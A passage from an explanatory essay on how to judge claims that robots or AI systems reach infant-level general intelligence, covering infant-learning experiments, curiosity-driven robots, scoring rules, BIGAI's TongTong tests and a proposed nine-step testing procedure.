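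The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's headcam footage, and it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A much larger OpenAI model, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* stresses that the network was generic, with no built-in clues about language. A scientist quoted in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* took the result to mean that infants may need little specialised machinery to start learning words.

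That is fair up to a point, but the model's score fell to about 35% on pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background. It had mostly learned what this child's own objects, such as a ball, looked like. The model also had help from the transcripts, in which speech was already separated from other sound. Infants hear a continuous stream of sound, and The India Forum's *Beyond Big Data* argues that they must be born with some way of separating speech from other noise before they can learn any words.

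Uri Hasson of Princeton University and colleagues recorded the speech around eight children during their first 1,000 days and trained a separate model directly on the audio from each child. Their study appeared in *Science* in November 2026, and Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported on it in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* for the Russian science site N + 1. The models had no prior knowledge of language. One part of each model cut the audio into 20-millisecond slices, and another learned to predict what came next. Each model received the recordings day by day, in the order the child had heard them, and at the end of each day it went over that day's audio again, in imitation of what the brain is thought to do during sleep.

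The models learned to recognise the sounds of English in about one simulated year. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. Models that skipped the nightly repetition also learned far fewer, even when each day's recordings were plentiful.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn some language from about as much speech as a child hears. It suggests that Frank's remark about GPT-2 is more a criticism of one way of training than a general law. However, these models only had audio, so they could learn that "cup" is a word without learning what a cup is. The team plans to add gestures and facial expressions. A thousand days is also about 33 months, which is past infancy.

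Order and repetition don't always help a system learn. Many entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more words than a child might hear, have tried starting with the simplest sentences and moving to harder ones. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, this approach has been disappointing.

Head-camera video has produced no comparable knowledge of objects, since Su and colleagues' model stayed at chance on IntPhys 2. The three children who recorded the video wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, or only about 2% of their waking time. More footage might help, but an older experiment gives reason to doubt that watching is enough. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel, so that one kitten walked while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walking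 kittens learned to judge depth normally, but the passengers did not until they were free to walk around.

An infant's own movements also determine what it sees. Complexity's *Nature of Intelligence Ep 4 Babies vs Machines* describes head-camera research by the psychologist Linda Smith. She found that what infants see changes as they gain control of their bodies, in an order that seems to make learning easier. A model trained on the recordings learns from what the infants chose to look at, without choosing anything itself.

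### Choosing what to do next

Infants explore selectively. In an experiment that Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson published in 2015, 11-month-olds saw a toy appear to roll through a wall, or to roll off a ledge and stay in the air. When they then got the toy, the infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Nobody had asked them to do anything, but they seemed to be testing the property that had just surprised them.

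Engineers can give a robot something similar by rewarding it for finding things out. Jun Tani's laboratory at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has tried teaching robots words through action both with and without such a reward. In an early 2025 study by Prasanna Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, a robot arm learned from prepared examples to carry out commands made of a verb and a noun, such as moving a coloured block to the left. The researchers trained it on 80% of the possible combinations and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 57% of the untrained combinations when there were 9 combinations in total (3 verbs and 3 nouns), and on 71% when there were 40.

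That robot had no say in what it practised. In Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, the robot has to discover for itself which movements satisfy a command. It exists only in simulation and looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. Each trial goes as follows:

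1. Two objects appear at random positions, and the robot receives a command such as "push left red pillar". There are 6 verbs, 6 colours and 5 shapes, which makes 180 commands.
2. The robot has 30 steps in which to move.
3. If it does anything that matches one of the 180 commands, a "tutor" voice names what it has done, even if that was not what it had been told to do.
4. If it carries out the actual command, it gets a reward and the trial ends.

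Training used 60 of the commands and kept the other 120 for testing. The robot learned to choose movements that minimise

$$G = -\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big]}_{\text{curiosity}} - \underbrace{r}_{\text{reward}} - \underbrace{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{variety of movement}}$$

where $p(z)$ is the robot's estimate of its situation before it takes in the latest sensations and $q(z)$ is its estimate afterwards. The curiosity term measures how far the estimate shifted. Because all three terms have a minus sign, a movement scores well if it teaches the robot something, earns the reward or keeps its behaviour varied. Rewarding a change in the estimate should work better than rewarding surprise alone. A robot that only sought surprise might sit for ever in front of a television showing static, which is always unpredictable and never informative.

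The main comparison was between ten robots with the curiosity term and ten without it. After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, and the others carried out 41%. When Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for another 60,000 rounds, they reached 80.8%. This result is the basis for headlines saying that curious robots learn twice as fast, such as the one on *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* (Agarwal, 2026). That is about right for this task. As Tinker and colleagues say, curiosity saved time but was not essential.

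Vocabulary size mattered even more. With 4 verbs, 4 colours and 3 shapes, the robot succeeded on only 29% of unpractised commands. Presumably it could memorise whole commands when the vocabulary was small, but a larger vocabulary forced it to learn "red" separately from "push". In another experiment the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, and most of the robots got these exceptions right, then wrong, then right again. Children do something similar with irregular verbs when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

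The robots learned slowly. At one trial a minute, 60,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, or about three months of a 12-month-old's waking life, and would produce a vocabulary of 17 words for one arena. The infants who generalised from four examples had a far easier task and months of other experience, while the robots started from nothing. Tinker and colleagues suggest giving later versions some basic perception and movement first.

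The bigger limitation for this criterion is that the robot never chose its own goal. Every trial came with a command, and curiosity affected only how the robot carried it out. In the fullest version, the robot was also curious about the tutor's voice, so getting the tutor to name an unexpected action was rewarding in itself. This is a good imitation of a toddler who drops a spoon to hear what the parent will say, but it depends on a tutor who correctly names everything, which few homes have.

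To test for self-chosen goals, a tester should leave the robot in a room with unfamiliar toys and no instructions for several hours, then check whether it can do things with them that it couldn't do before, such as opening a lid or getting a rattle to make noise. The tester should compare it with two copies. One moves at random for the same amount of time. The other is trained on the first robot's recordings, so, like the kitten in the basket, it gets the experience without controlling it. If the first robot learns no more than the random copy, it fails the test, even if its behavior looked like play.

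### Old skills and new objects

Robots that learn continually risk losing what they already know. Training a neural network on a new task changes the connections that store the old one, and performance on the old task can collapse. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

Infants forget too, and psychologists have measured how fast. From the 1960s onwards, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from an infant's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Infants soon kicked more. She brought them back after a delay, with the ribbon disconnected, and compared their kicking with the end of training:

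$$\text{Retention ratio} = \frac{\text{kicks per minute after the delay}}{\text{kicks per minute at the end of training}}$$

An infant who kicked 20 times a minute after training and 18 times a minute a week later would score 0.9. After two short training sessions, 2-month-olds remembered for a day or two, 3-month-olds for about a week and 6-month-olds for about two weeks. By 18 months, children remembered a similar task with a toy train for about 13 weeks.

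The same ratio works for a robot, but a delay tests very little unless the robot learns other things during it, because a file on a disk doesn't fade in a week. Suppose a robot finds hidden toys 90% of the time and stacks blocks 80% of the time when it first learns each skill. After a month of learning other things, it scores 85% and 40%. The average loss is 22.5 points, which hides the fact that its success rate at stacking has halved.

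A robot whose network never changes forgets nothing, so it will score perfectly on this measure without learning anything. Many current robots have fixed networks, as do most chatbots between versions, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Retention therefore counts only if the robot has gained new skills over the same period. The builders must not retrain it during that period on examples they have picked, because they would then be doing some of the learning for it. Automatic repetition overnight seems fair, since infants sleep a great deal and repetition helped Hasson's models.

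"New objects" also needs defining, because objects can be new to different degrees. The Okinawa robots faced only new combinations of colours and shapes they had seen in training. Vong's model had to recognise new examples of familiar kinds of object, and did only modestly better than guessing. A harder test is to apply a learned rule to objects that have nothing else in common with the earlier ones. Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik reported in 2014 that children of 18 to 30 months could do this after a few demonstrations. The children saw that a toy played music when an experimenter put two identical blocks on it, but stayed silent for two different blocks. When given a choice between pairs of new blocks, most of them chose the identical pair.

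Infants don't always transfer a skill to a new object. Rovee-Collier's 3-month-olds did not kick a day later if she had hung up a different mobile. A robot that needs to relearn a skill for each new toy may therefore match a 3-month-old quite well.

### Twelve requirements and ten bits

All the measures so far use toys, words or pictures, which a robot may have encountered before. In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matej Šprogar of the University of Maribor proposes a test that replaces them with a stream of signals, each made of ten bits. The signals have no meaning, so knowledge of cups or English does not help. The system receives one signal at a time and predicts the next. It has learned a sequence when it can reproduce the whole sequence using its own predictions as input.

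Šprogar's hypothesis is that any system with human-level general intelligence must meet twelve requirements:

| Requirement | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Uninformed start | Every copy begins in the same state, with no knowledge of its surroundings |
| 2. Determinism | The same history of signals always leads to the same state |
| 3. Trace | Every signal has a lasting effect that nothing later can erase |
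| 4. Time | The order of the signals matters |
| 5. Refractory period | It can learn a repeating sequence only if no bit is on twice in a row |
| 6. Saturation | It eventually meets sequences it can't learn, but can always learn sequences of two signals |
| 7. Temporal adaptability | Having learned one rhythm, it can learn a slower one |
| 8. Content sensitivity | Some sequences take longer to learn than others |
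| 9. Context sensitivity | Learning time depends on what it has learned before |
| 10. Denoising | It can continue a familiar sequence when one bit is wrong |
| 11. Generalisation | It applies a rule to a signal it has never seen |
| 12. Real-time liveness | It doesn't slow down as experience builds up |

In the test for generalisation, for example, the system learns several sequences in which a pattern appears, moves one place to the right at each step, and stops. It learns them in a mixed order, so it has to remember each one while learning the others. Then it receives a pattern that was in none of them, 0001001000, and has to predict 0000100100. An untrained copy must fail to predict this, to show that the training was necessary.

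Šprogar's testbed, AGITB, has one test per requirement and no partial credit. Tests with random signals run 5,000 times, and a single failure is a failure overall. If the twelve requirements are necessary, failing any of them rules a system out. Passing proves much less, as Šprogar showed by building a learner from a small neural network, some statistics about which bits follow which, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts. After he tuned it against its own failures, it passed all twelve tests, but he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense.

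He concludes that a pass is meaningful only if the system's builders did not know the tests. This is hard to verify because the tests are public, and nobody has yet reported a system that passes under that condition.

How much a failure counts depends on whether the requirements are necessary, and some are doubtful. Requirement 5 is based on the fact that neurons can't fire again immediately after firing. But Šprogar also says that a bit can stand for a pixel, and a pixel can stay bright for as long as a lamp is on. An infant can easily learn that lamps stay on, yet a system that could learn such sequences in addition to all the others would fail the test because of that extra ability. Requirement 3, taken literally, calls for unlimited memory, as Šprogar acknowledges, so the test only checks a limited version. The test also requires a system to perform correctly 5,000 times in a row, which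 no infant does at anything.

AGITB is also a test of a learning method rather than a robot. To apply it, someone would have to take out the robot's learning software and feed it ten-bit signals, and many robots would have nothing suitable to take out. When Šprogar tried a small network that learns continuously, he found that after a long history it could lose the ability to learn even sequences of two signals, unless he restricted how fast and how far its connections could change. A robot could likewise keep its old skills but gradually become unable to learn new ones, which tests of forgetting would miss. A tester should compare how many trials the robot needs to reach criterion in the first week and several months later.

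### Whether pretraining disqualifies a robot

Šprogar's criterion of an uninformed start would exclude every robot that runs on a pretrained model. The argument for excluding them is that an infant does not begin by learning from a large part of the internet. If a pretrained robot recognises a cup on its first day, it has learned about cups from photographs and descriptions made by people who already knew what cups were.

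The usual reply is that infants don't start from nothing either. Within about an hour of birth, newborns follow a face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as saying that humans "start out intelligent at simple things" and build on that, whereas AI can start out very dumb. Frank lists children's existing conceptual knowledge among the possible explanations for the data gap. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of evolution served as pretraining, and a test that required a robot to start as a blank slate would exclude infants too.

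Šprogar answers that inherited reflexes are not understanding and that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does start uninformed. Researchers on core knowledge have been arguing for decades about whether that is true, so the answer can't settle the matter.

The two kinds of head start differ in size and content, however. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes of information, and only part of it concerns the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has pointed out that this is far too little to specify the brain's connections one by one. The genome can pass on rules for growing a brain and perhaps a few expectations about objects and faces. Evolution prepared infants for solid objects and other people, but not for facecloths and pink bracelets in particular. A large pretrained model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and its training data included pictures of towels, instructions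 for opening jars and very probably descriptions of Piaget's experiments.

So the comparison with evolution justifies some head start, but not one that contains the answers. Whether a pretrained model is acceptable also depends on what the builder has claimed. A builder who uses one can't truthfully say that the robot learned about the world from scratch, like a baby, however well it performs. The builder could still be right that the robot learns new things as quickly as a 12-month-old, because a 12-month-old also brings a good deal of earlier learning to any new task.

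A tester can check the second claim with a rule made up after the robot's training ended, for example that a box plays music only when the heavier of two blocks is on the left. Two copies of the pretrained robot try the box repeatedly. One learns from its attempts as usual, and the other has its memory wiped and its network restored after each attempt. If only the first copy gets steadily better, the improvement came from its own experience with the box, and the tester can compare the number of attempts it needed with the number that 12-month-olds need. If both copies do equally well from the start, the rule was probably not as new as the tester thought.

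## Many abilities in one system: what makes the intelligence general

Four separate programs could meet the first four criteria without sharing anything. One program might control an arm that finds hidden toys and record where a toy went, but a separate program that follows people's gaze could not use that record to work out what a person was looking for.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which built the virtual child TongTong, similarly notes on its web page *Specialized Testing* that AlphaGo's ability to beat professional Go players does not imply that it can handle objects or reason about people. Adding a gripper and a chatbot to AlphaGo would give it more abilities, but it still could not hand a Go stone to a child reaching for one unless the parts could use each other's results.

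Requiring a single program would be too strict, since the human brain also has specialised areas. A better test is a task that combines several abilities. Suppose a robot remembers where a toy is in 90% of trials, works out which of two people wants it in 80%, and hands it over in 90%. If the three steps succeed or fail independently, the robot should get the toy to the right person in about 65% of trials (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If it manages only 20%, the parts probably don't work together. A small shortfall would be much weaker evidence, because infants also find it harder to do three things in a row.

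### Averages and minimum scores

The usual way to sum up several abilities is to average them. Here is an invented example, with the average 12-month-old set at 100 on each ability:

| Ability | Robot | Average 12-month-old |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and moving objects | 300 | 100 |
| Detecting impossible events | 150 | 100 |
| Following a person's gaze | 40 | 100 |
| Learning a new skill in a few attempts | 10 | 100 |
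| Finding a hidden toy | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | **100** | **100** |

By this measure the robot is exactly as capable as a 12-month-old, but it can't find a hidden toy at all and hardly learns. Its speed at moving objects has paid for both failures. Other rules give the same robot very different results:

| Rule | Robot's result |
|---|---|
| Average | 100 |
| Average, with every score above 100 cut to 100 | 50 |
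| Geometric mean (multiply the five scores and take the fifth root) | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 |

Capping the scores stops the robot from earning extra credit for superhuman skill, but a score of 50 still suggests that it has half of an infant's ability. The geometric mean drops to 0 when an ability is missing, but it is unstable near zero. If the robot scored 1 instead of 0 on the hidden toy, its geometric mean would jump to 28. Requiring a minimum score on every ability is simpler and harder to game.

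The scores themselves also need some care. If 12-month-olds find the toy in 80% of trials, a robot that picks one of two cloths at random finds it in 50%, which looks like 63% of an infant's ability. A tester can correct for guessing with

$$s = 100 \times \frac{r - c}{b - c}$$

where *r* is the robot's success rate, *b* is the infants' and *c* is the rate expected from guessing. The robot that guesses then scores 0, and one that succeeds in 62% of trials scores 40. A perfect robot would score 167. Scores as high as 300 mostly come from open-ended measures, such as how many objects the robot moves in a minute, so an average also depends on which measures the tester happened to choose.

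The minimum score for each ability must be below the average infant's. About half of all infants fall below the average on any one ability, so if the five abilities were unrelated, only about 3% of infants would reach it on all five. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lists milestones that at least 75% of children reach by a given age, but requiring five unrelated ones could still exclude three quarters of healthy children. For 90% of infants to pass the whole set, about 98% would have to reach each minimum. Infants' abilities are related, so the real figures would be less extreme, but a tester should still give the whole set to a group of infants before using it on a robot.

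The minimum should apply to each ability rather than to one way of testing it. A blind infant fails every test that involves watching, but can search for a toy by touch and follow a person's voice instead of their gaze. Requiring the visual tests would deny general intelligence to that infant. A robot should also be allowed a different test of the same ability, provided that it passes.

### The uneven profile of GPT-5

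The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues caps each of its ten domains at 10 percentage points, so even superhuman mathematics can't earn more. Their scores for two OpenAI models were as follows:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
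| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. That domain covers retaining new information, such as the gist of a story or a user's correction, and using it later. Three-month-olds have a simple form of this ability, since they can remember for a week that kicking moves a mobile.

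With a capped total, a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, as under a minimum rule. Below 100%, the total behaves like an ordinary average, so a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any new memories. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean it was more than halfway to AGI. These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. A current profile could look quite different, but it would still need to be read domain by domain.

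### How old is TongTong?

BIGAI sums up TongTong's many abilities as a single number, an age. The South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* described what visitors saw at TongTong's debut in 2024. When programmed to like tidiness, TongTong straightened a crooked picture frame without being told to, and fetched a stool if the frame was too high. If someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped it up. A child would need to combine several abilities to do these things, so they are more relevant to general intelligence than another score on a narrow test. But a demonstration doesn't show how often the behaviour fails, or what happens with a mess the builders didn't plan for.

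*Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) reported that the institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, said TongTong had "a complete mindset and value system" like that of a three- or four-year-old. A year later the institute unveiled TongTong 2.0. Global Times (2025) gave the new version's age as five to six and the original's as two to three, a year younger than in the 2024 reports. A Peking University web page described TongTong as growing from a three-year-old into a six-year-old over about the same period and added that "she's growing up".

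These ages are hard to check. The test is BIGAI's own, and none of these reports includes TongTong's score on any single task or real children's results. The main article on the Tong test first appeared in August 2023, before the debut, and describes a design rather than results.

That design treats breadth more carefully than the publicity does. Peng and colleagues proposed breaking each task down into the abilities it needs. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in motor skill, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent therefore gets six scores, one for values and one for each of the five abilities, instead of a single age. The platform is supposed to generate new scenes for every test so that an agent can't memorise the answers. According to the institute, the test had nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones by the time TongTong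 debuted.

The design could hide a missing ability, however, because an agent's level in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete. Taken literally, this rule places an agent at level 3 in vision even if it completes just one level-3 task and fails most level-2 ones. Like the stopping rule in the Bayley scales, this shortcut suits children better than machines.

The platform's other feature is an adapter for incomplete systems, which supplies any ability a model lacks from a library of built-in software. This is convenient for testing a chatbot that has no body. But if the platform supplies an agent's motor skills, the agent's score for motor skill partly reflects the platform's software. The test can then measure the agent's breadth only if the results list which abilities the platform supplied.

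### Eight household tasks

BIGAI has published much more detail about other companies' models. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks inspired by early childhood. They had the models control a virtual person in a simulated home, and in an example prompt they told the model that it was a young girl.

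At each step a model received three camera views joined into one picture. For every task except counting and choosing gifts, the paper's appendix also lists each object's name, colour, type and position among the inputs. The model then chose from a list of ready-made actions, some of which combined several movements, such as walking to an object and picking it up. The simulator therefore handled much of the perception and all of the motor control.

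| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gift, for example for a sick friend | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Counting objects or people of a certain kind | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting or tidying a table | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Tidying a room | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Packing for a trip | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Building a shape from blocks | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Doing a jigsaw puzzle | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Finding out what buttons do | 3.3 | 5.0 |
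| **Average** | **24.5** | **26.6** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 24.53 out of 100. The last column shows the scores that would result from using the best model for each task. Their average would be only 26.6, so the models mostly shared the same weaknesses.

The button task is the most interesting one for infant-level claims. The model had to press buttons in a room, see whether they controlled a door, a fan or a light, and describe the result in words. Toddlers do the first two parts for fun. The models did best on tasks like choosing a suitable present for Mother's Day, which no 18-month-old could do. Their profile of abilities is therefore closer to the reverse of a child's, which is a good reason not to convert their average score into an age.

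The score of 24.53 is hard to interpret because the study has no scores from children or adults to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues say they assumed people could reliably do the tasks. That is probably true in a real home, but a six-year-old controlling a virtual girl through a list of functions might do badly too. The scoring also differs from task to task. A room-tidying score is the share of items put away correctly, while a table-setting score is a judgement of how sensible and neat the arrangement looks. An average of the two has no clear unit, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not make the tasks equally difficult.

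The study shows that models with good scores in conversation and mathematics could fail at simple sequences of household actions even when they did not have to control muscles or motors. Its scores also rank the models on these tasks, though the top few are too close together for their order to mean much. Part of the failure may come from the set-up, since the researchers deliberately left out memory systems and other add-ons to measure the models alone. A robot builder would normally include them.

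### Asking the parents

A later paper from the institute, *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), tried to supply the missing comparison. Parents of children aged 36 to 72 months rated their children on 124 behaviours, using a scale from −2 (can't do it at all) to 2 (can do it fully). One of the behaviours was warning a parent carrying a pile of books towards a puddle. The researchers kept 333 of the 343 questionnaires.

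The answers help explain why averages work better for children than for machines. Their internal consistency was 0.965 out of 1, which means that children rated highly for some behaviours tended to be rated highly for the others. Some of this consistency is probably artificial, because long questionnaires tend to produce it and a proud parent may be generous throughout. But older children are also better at most things, so a child's average is a fair guide to what the child can do. Nobody has shown that averages are a fair guide for AI models, and the household scores suggest that they aren't.

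The team then tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same eight kinds of task. Six-year-olds averaged above 50 out of 100 on each. Some models matched them at packing a suitcase, but all four scored lower on the other seven. The two sets of scores measure different things, so they don't fully supply the child baseline that the earlier study lacked. The children's scores are based on parents' opinions about everyday life, while researchers graded the models' performances in a simulator by hand. The paper lists both scoring methods as limitations and recommends observing children directly.

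The models' scores also differ from those in the 2025 study. Some models scored above 50 for packing in the 2026 paper, whereas none of the 17 models in the 2025 study scored above 12.4. On the button task, the four models scored around 30, compared with 5 or less in the earlier study. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so better models can't explain the difference. The set-up or the grading presumably changed, and if such a change can move a score from 3 to 30, neither score reliably measures a model's age.

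The researchers dropped tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten, because success would reveal little about a machine's stage of development. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it lowers the machine's average score. It doesn't affect the lowest score, which is another advantage of judging by minimums.

### Newer versions and newer models

The current Tong test keeps the six-dimension profile and adds tests of generalisation, autonomy and values. In *General Testing*, BIGAI also promises to compare agents directly with children on the same tasks, such as tidying a room, and gives ages three to four and five to six as examples of its stages. The city of Beijing has issued a local standard, in force since September 2026, for testing the visual cognition of AGI in the home. Judging by its title, the standard covers only one kind of ability, so meeting it would not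 show that a system is general.

The institute has also released its simulator, with source code that anyone can download. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor town. People have taken some of the tests in the simulator. In one, they collected all the paper balls scattered around a set of rooms in every trial, while a trained AI agent did so in 60% of trials. For the eight household tasks, though, the paper repeats the 2025 results without any human scores.

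A second ranking on the institute's website shows why such scores are needed. It covers tasks that software generates inside homes the models have not encountered before. People averaged 74.74 out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 67.70, about 91% of the human score. But *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026), the paper behind the ranking, reports that models did surprisingly poorly on basic perception and had little awareness of how to interact in three dimensions, weaknesses that the overall score doesn't show.

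None of these figures describes the best models of late 2026. In a copy of BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* from late November 2026, the top five models for household tasks were all from 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 24.53. The institute had probably not posted results for 2026 models, since at least one would likely have made the top five. Current models may do better at household tasks.

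A separate competition in simulated housework, run by Stanford University, gives a rough idea of how well software built for the purpose performed in November 2025. The top entry on its *Challenge Leaderboard* fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the held-out test and scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit. Both figures are useful to an engineer, but the full-completion rate matters more to someone who wants the housework done.

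All of these tests start well above infancy. The parents' questionnaire begins at 36 months, and a 12-month-old can't follow an instruction to pack for summer camp. But infants do combine abilities. In 2006 Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues reported that when an adult was searching for an object she had lost track of, 12-month-olds pointed to it more often than to another object that had also been moved. This requires an infant to remember where the object is, work out which one the adult wants, and control an arm well enough to point. Testers could put a robot in the same situation, without instructions and with a stranger doing the searching. A robot that passes separate tests of memory, understanding goals and pointing, but does nothing while the stranger searches, isn't combining those abilities as an infant does.

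## How to test a particular robot

A robot can succeed at any of the tasks described so far without having the ability that the task is supposed to measure. Someone out of sight may be steering it, its builders may have trained it on the same toys, or they may have filmed fifty attempts and shown the best one. Psychologists, medical researchers and AI evaluators have all met versions of these problems, and a tester can borrow their remedies. There is no standard procedure for claims about infant-level intelligence, but a reasonable one would have nine steps:

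1. State the age in months and the abilities that the robot is supposed to have.
2. Write down in advance which results would refute the claim.
3. Freeze the software.
4. Disclose all pretraining, scripts and remote control.
5. Set held-out tasks, with objects and people that are new to the robot.
6. Run baselines on the same tasks.
7. Have outsiders run and score the trials blind.
8. Publish every trial.
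9. Repeat the test somewhere else.

### Before the first trial

A claim that a robot has infant-level intelligence can be tested only if it names an age and a list of abilities. Otherwise the builder can explain away any failure. If the robot can't find a hidden toy, the builder can say that 6-month-olds can't either, and if it can't follow a gaze, the builder can say that the claim was only about objects. The list also keeps the builder from relying on a good average score when the robot lacks some of the abilities. In 2013 researchers in Chicago gave an IQ test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a program with a large store of everyday facts, and news reports said it was as smart as a four-year-old. Gizmodo pointed out that it had done very well on vocabulary but much worse than average on "why" questions. Robert Sloan, who led the study, said that in a child such uneven scores "might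 be a symptom that something was wrong".

If the tester writes down in advance which results would refute the claim, the builder can't choose a measure of success after seeing the data. An example comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after researchers had to register their main measure of success before starting, 2 did. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A tester might write that the claim fails if the robot finds the toy in fewer than 70 of 100 trials, or if it scores below the threshold for any other ability on the list. The thresholds should follow the rule for comparing machines with infant averages.

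Freezing the software ensures that the system people hear about is the one that took the test. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, came second in LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes between anonymous chatbots. The version that Meta released to the public later came 32nd. A robot's builders could do something similar less visibly by adjusting the program after each failure, so that different trials test different versions. The freeze should stop the builders from changing the software but not the robot itself, which must be able to change in order to pass a test of learning. The tester should keep a copy of the software from the first day to measure what the robot has learned since.

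Disclosure matters most for remote control, because a viewer usually can't detect it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people elsewhere helped control them. When a guest asked, one robot said that a human was assisting it, but the presentation had not made this clear. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of an Optimus folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. Viewers noticed what looked like an operator's gloved hand at the edge of the picture.

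Remote control is a normal way to collect training data, and showing it openly is acceptable, but a test has to rule it out. The simplest way is to disconnect the robot from every network. Many robots would then stop working because they rely on a large model on a distant server. For these, the tester needs access to the server and a record of everything sent to the robot during the trials. Scripted movements are easier to detect, for example by moving a toy after the robot has started to reach for it. Commercial secrecy is not a good reason to withhold the training data, because the builder can disclose it to the tester in confidence.

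### During the trials

Testing a robot on held-out tasks keeps it from passing just because it has already seen the answers. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some easy problems from a programming contest site. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones, presumably because solutions to the older problems were in its training data. Anthropic's researchers had to allow for the same effect when they used language models to control robots, since many classic control tasks appear frequently in training text.

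Robots can also memorise movements. Several vision-language-action models score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates fell to zero in some settings. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target object with something else.

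The classic infant experiments are all public, so a tester has to keep the principle and change what the robot sees. For example, the tester could hide a spoon under a flowerpot in a room with ordinary clutter, instead of a toy under a cloth. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested generalist policies, which are programs meant to control a robot arm in many tasks without further training. In simulated homes, the policies' success rate at picking up a particular object fell by more than half when five or more other objects lay close to it. The policies had all been trained on a set of recordings called DROID, and only about 17% of a sample of those recordings had four or more objects near the target. A demonstration on a bare table can therefore make a robot look much more capable than it would be in a playroom.

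Guru and colleagues also set a two-choice search task that shows why a score means little without baselines. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one of them. After a moment the mugs drop and cover the ball, and the robot has about 20 seconds to lift the right mug. The results over 1,000 scenes were as follows:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five generalist policies | 0 to 0.3% |
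| Grasping program aimed at a random mug | 17.3% |
| Same grasping program, aimed by a model that remembers where the ball was | 28.2% |
| Planner that knows where everything is | 100% |

In this task with two choices, the system with a memory succeeded 28.2% of the time and the program that chose at random succeeded only 17.3% of the time, so the grasping software must fail often. If random aim is right half the time, the software lifts the mug it aims at in about 35% of attempts (2 × 17.3 = 34.6). Assuming that it grasped equally well in both cases, dividing 28.2 by 34.6 suggests that the system with a memory chose the right mug about 82% of the time, so its memory was fairly good and most of its failures came from poor grasping.

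The baselines also affect how to interpret the lowest scores. The generalist policies did far worse than random choice, so they were mostly failing to lift any mug, and their scores can't show whether they kept track of the ball. (They couldn't have, because none of them has a memory.) The planner shows that the arm can physically do the task, but the planner's perfect score was guaranteed because the researchers had discarded the scenes in which it failed.

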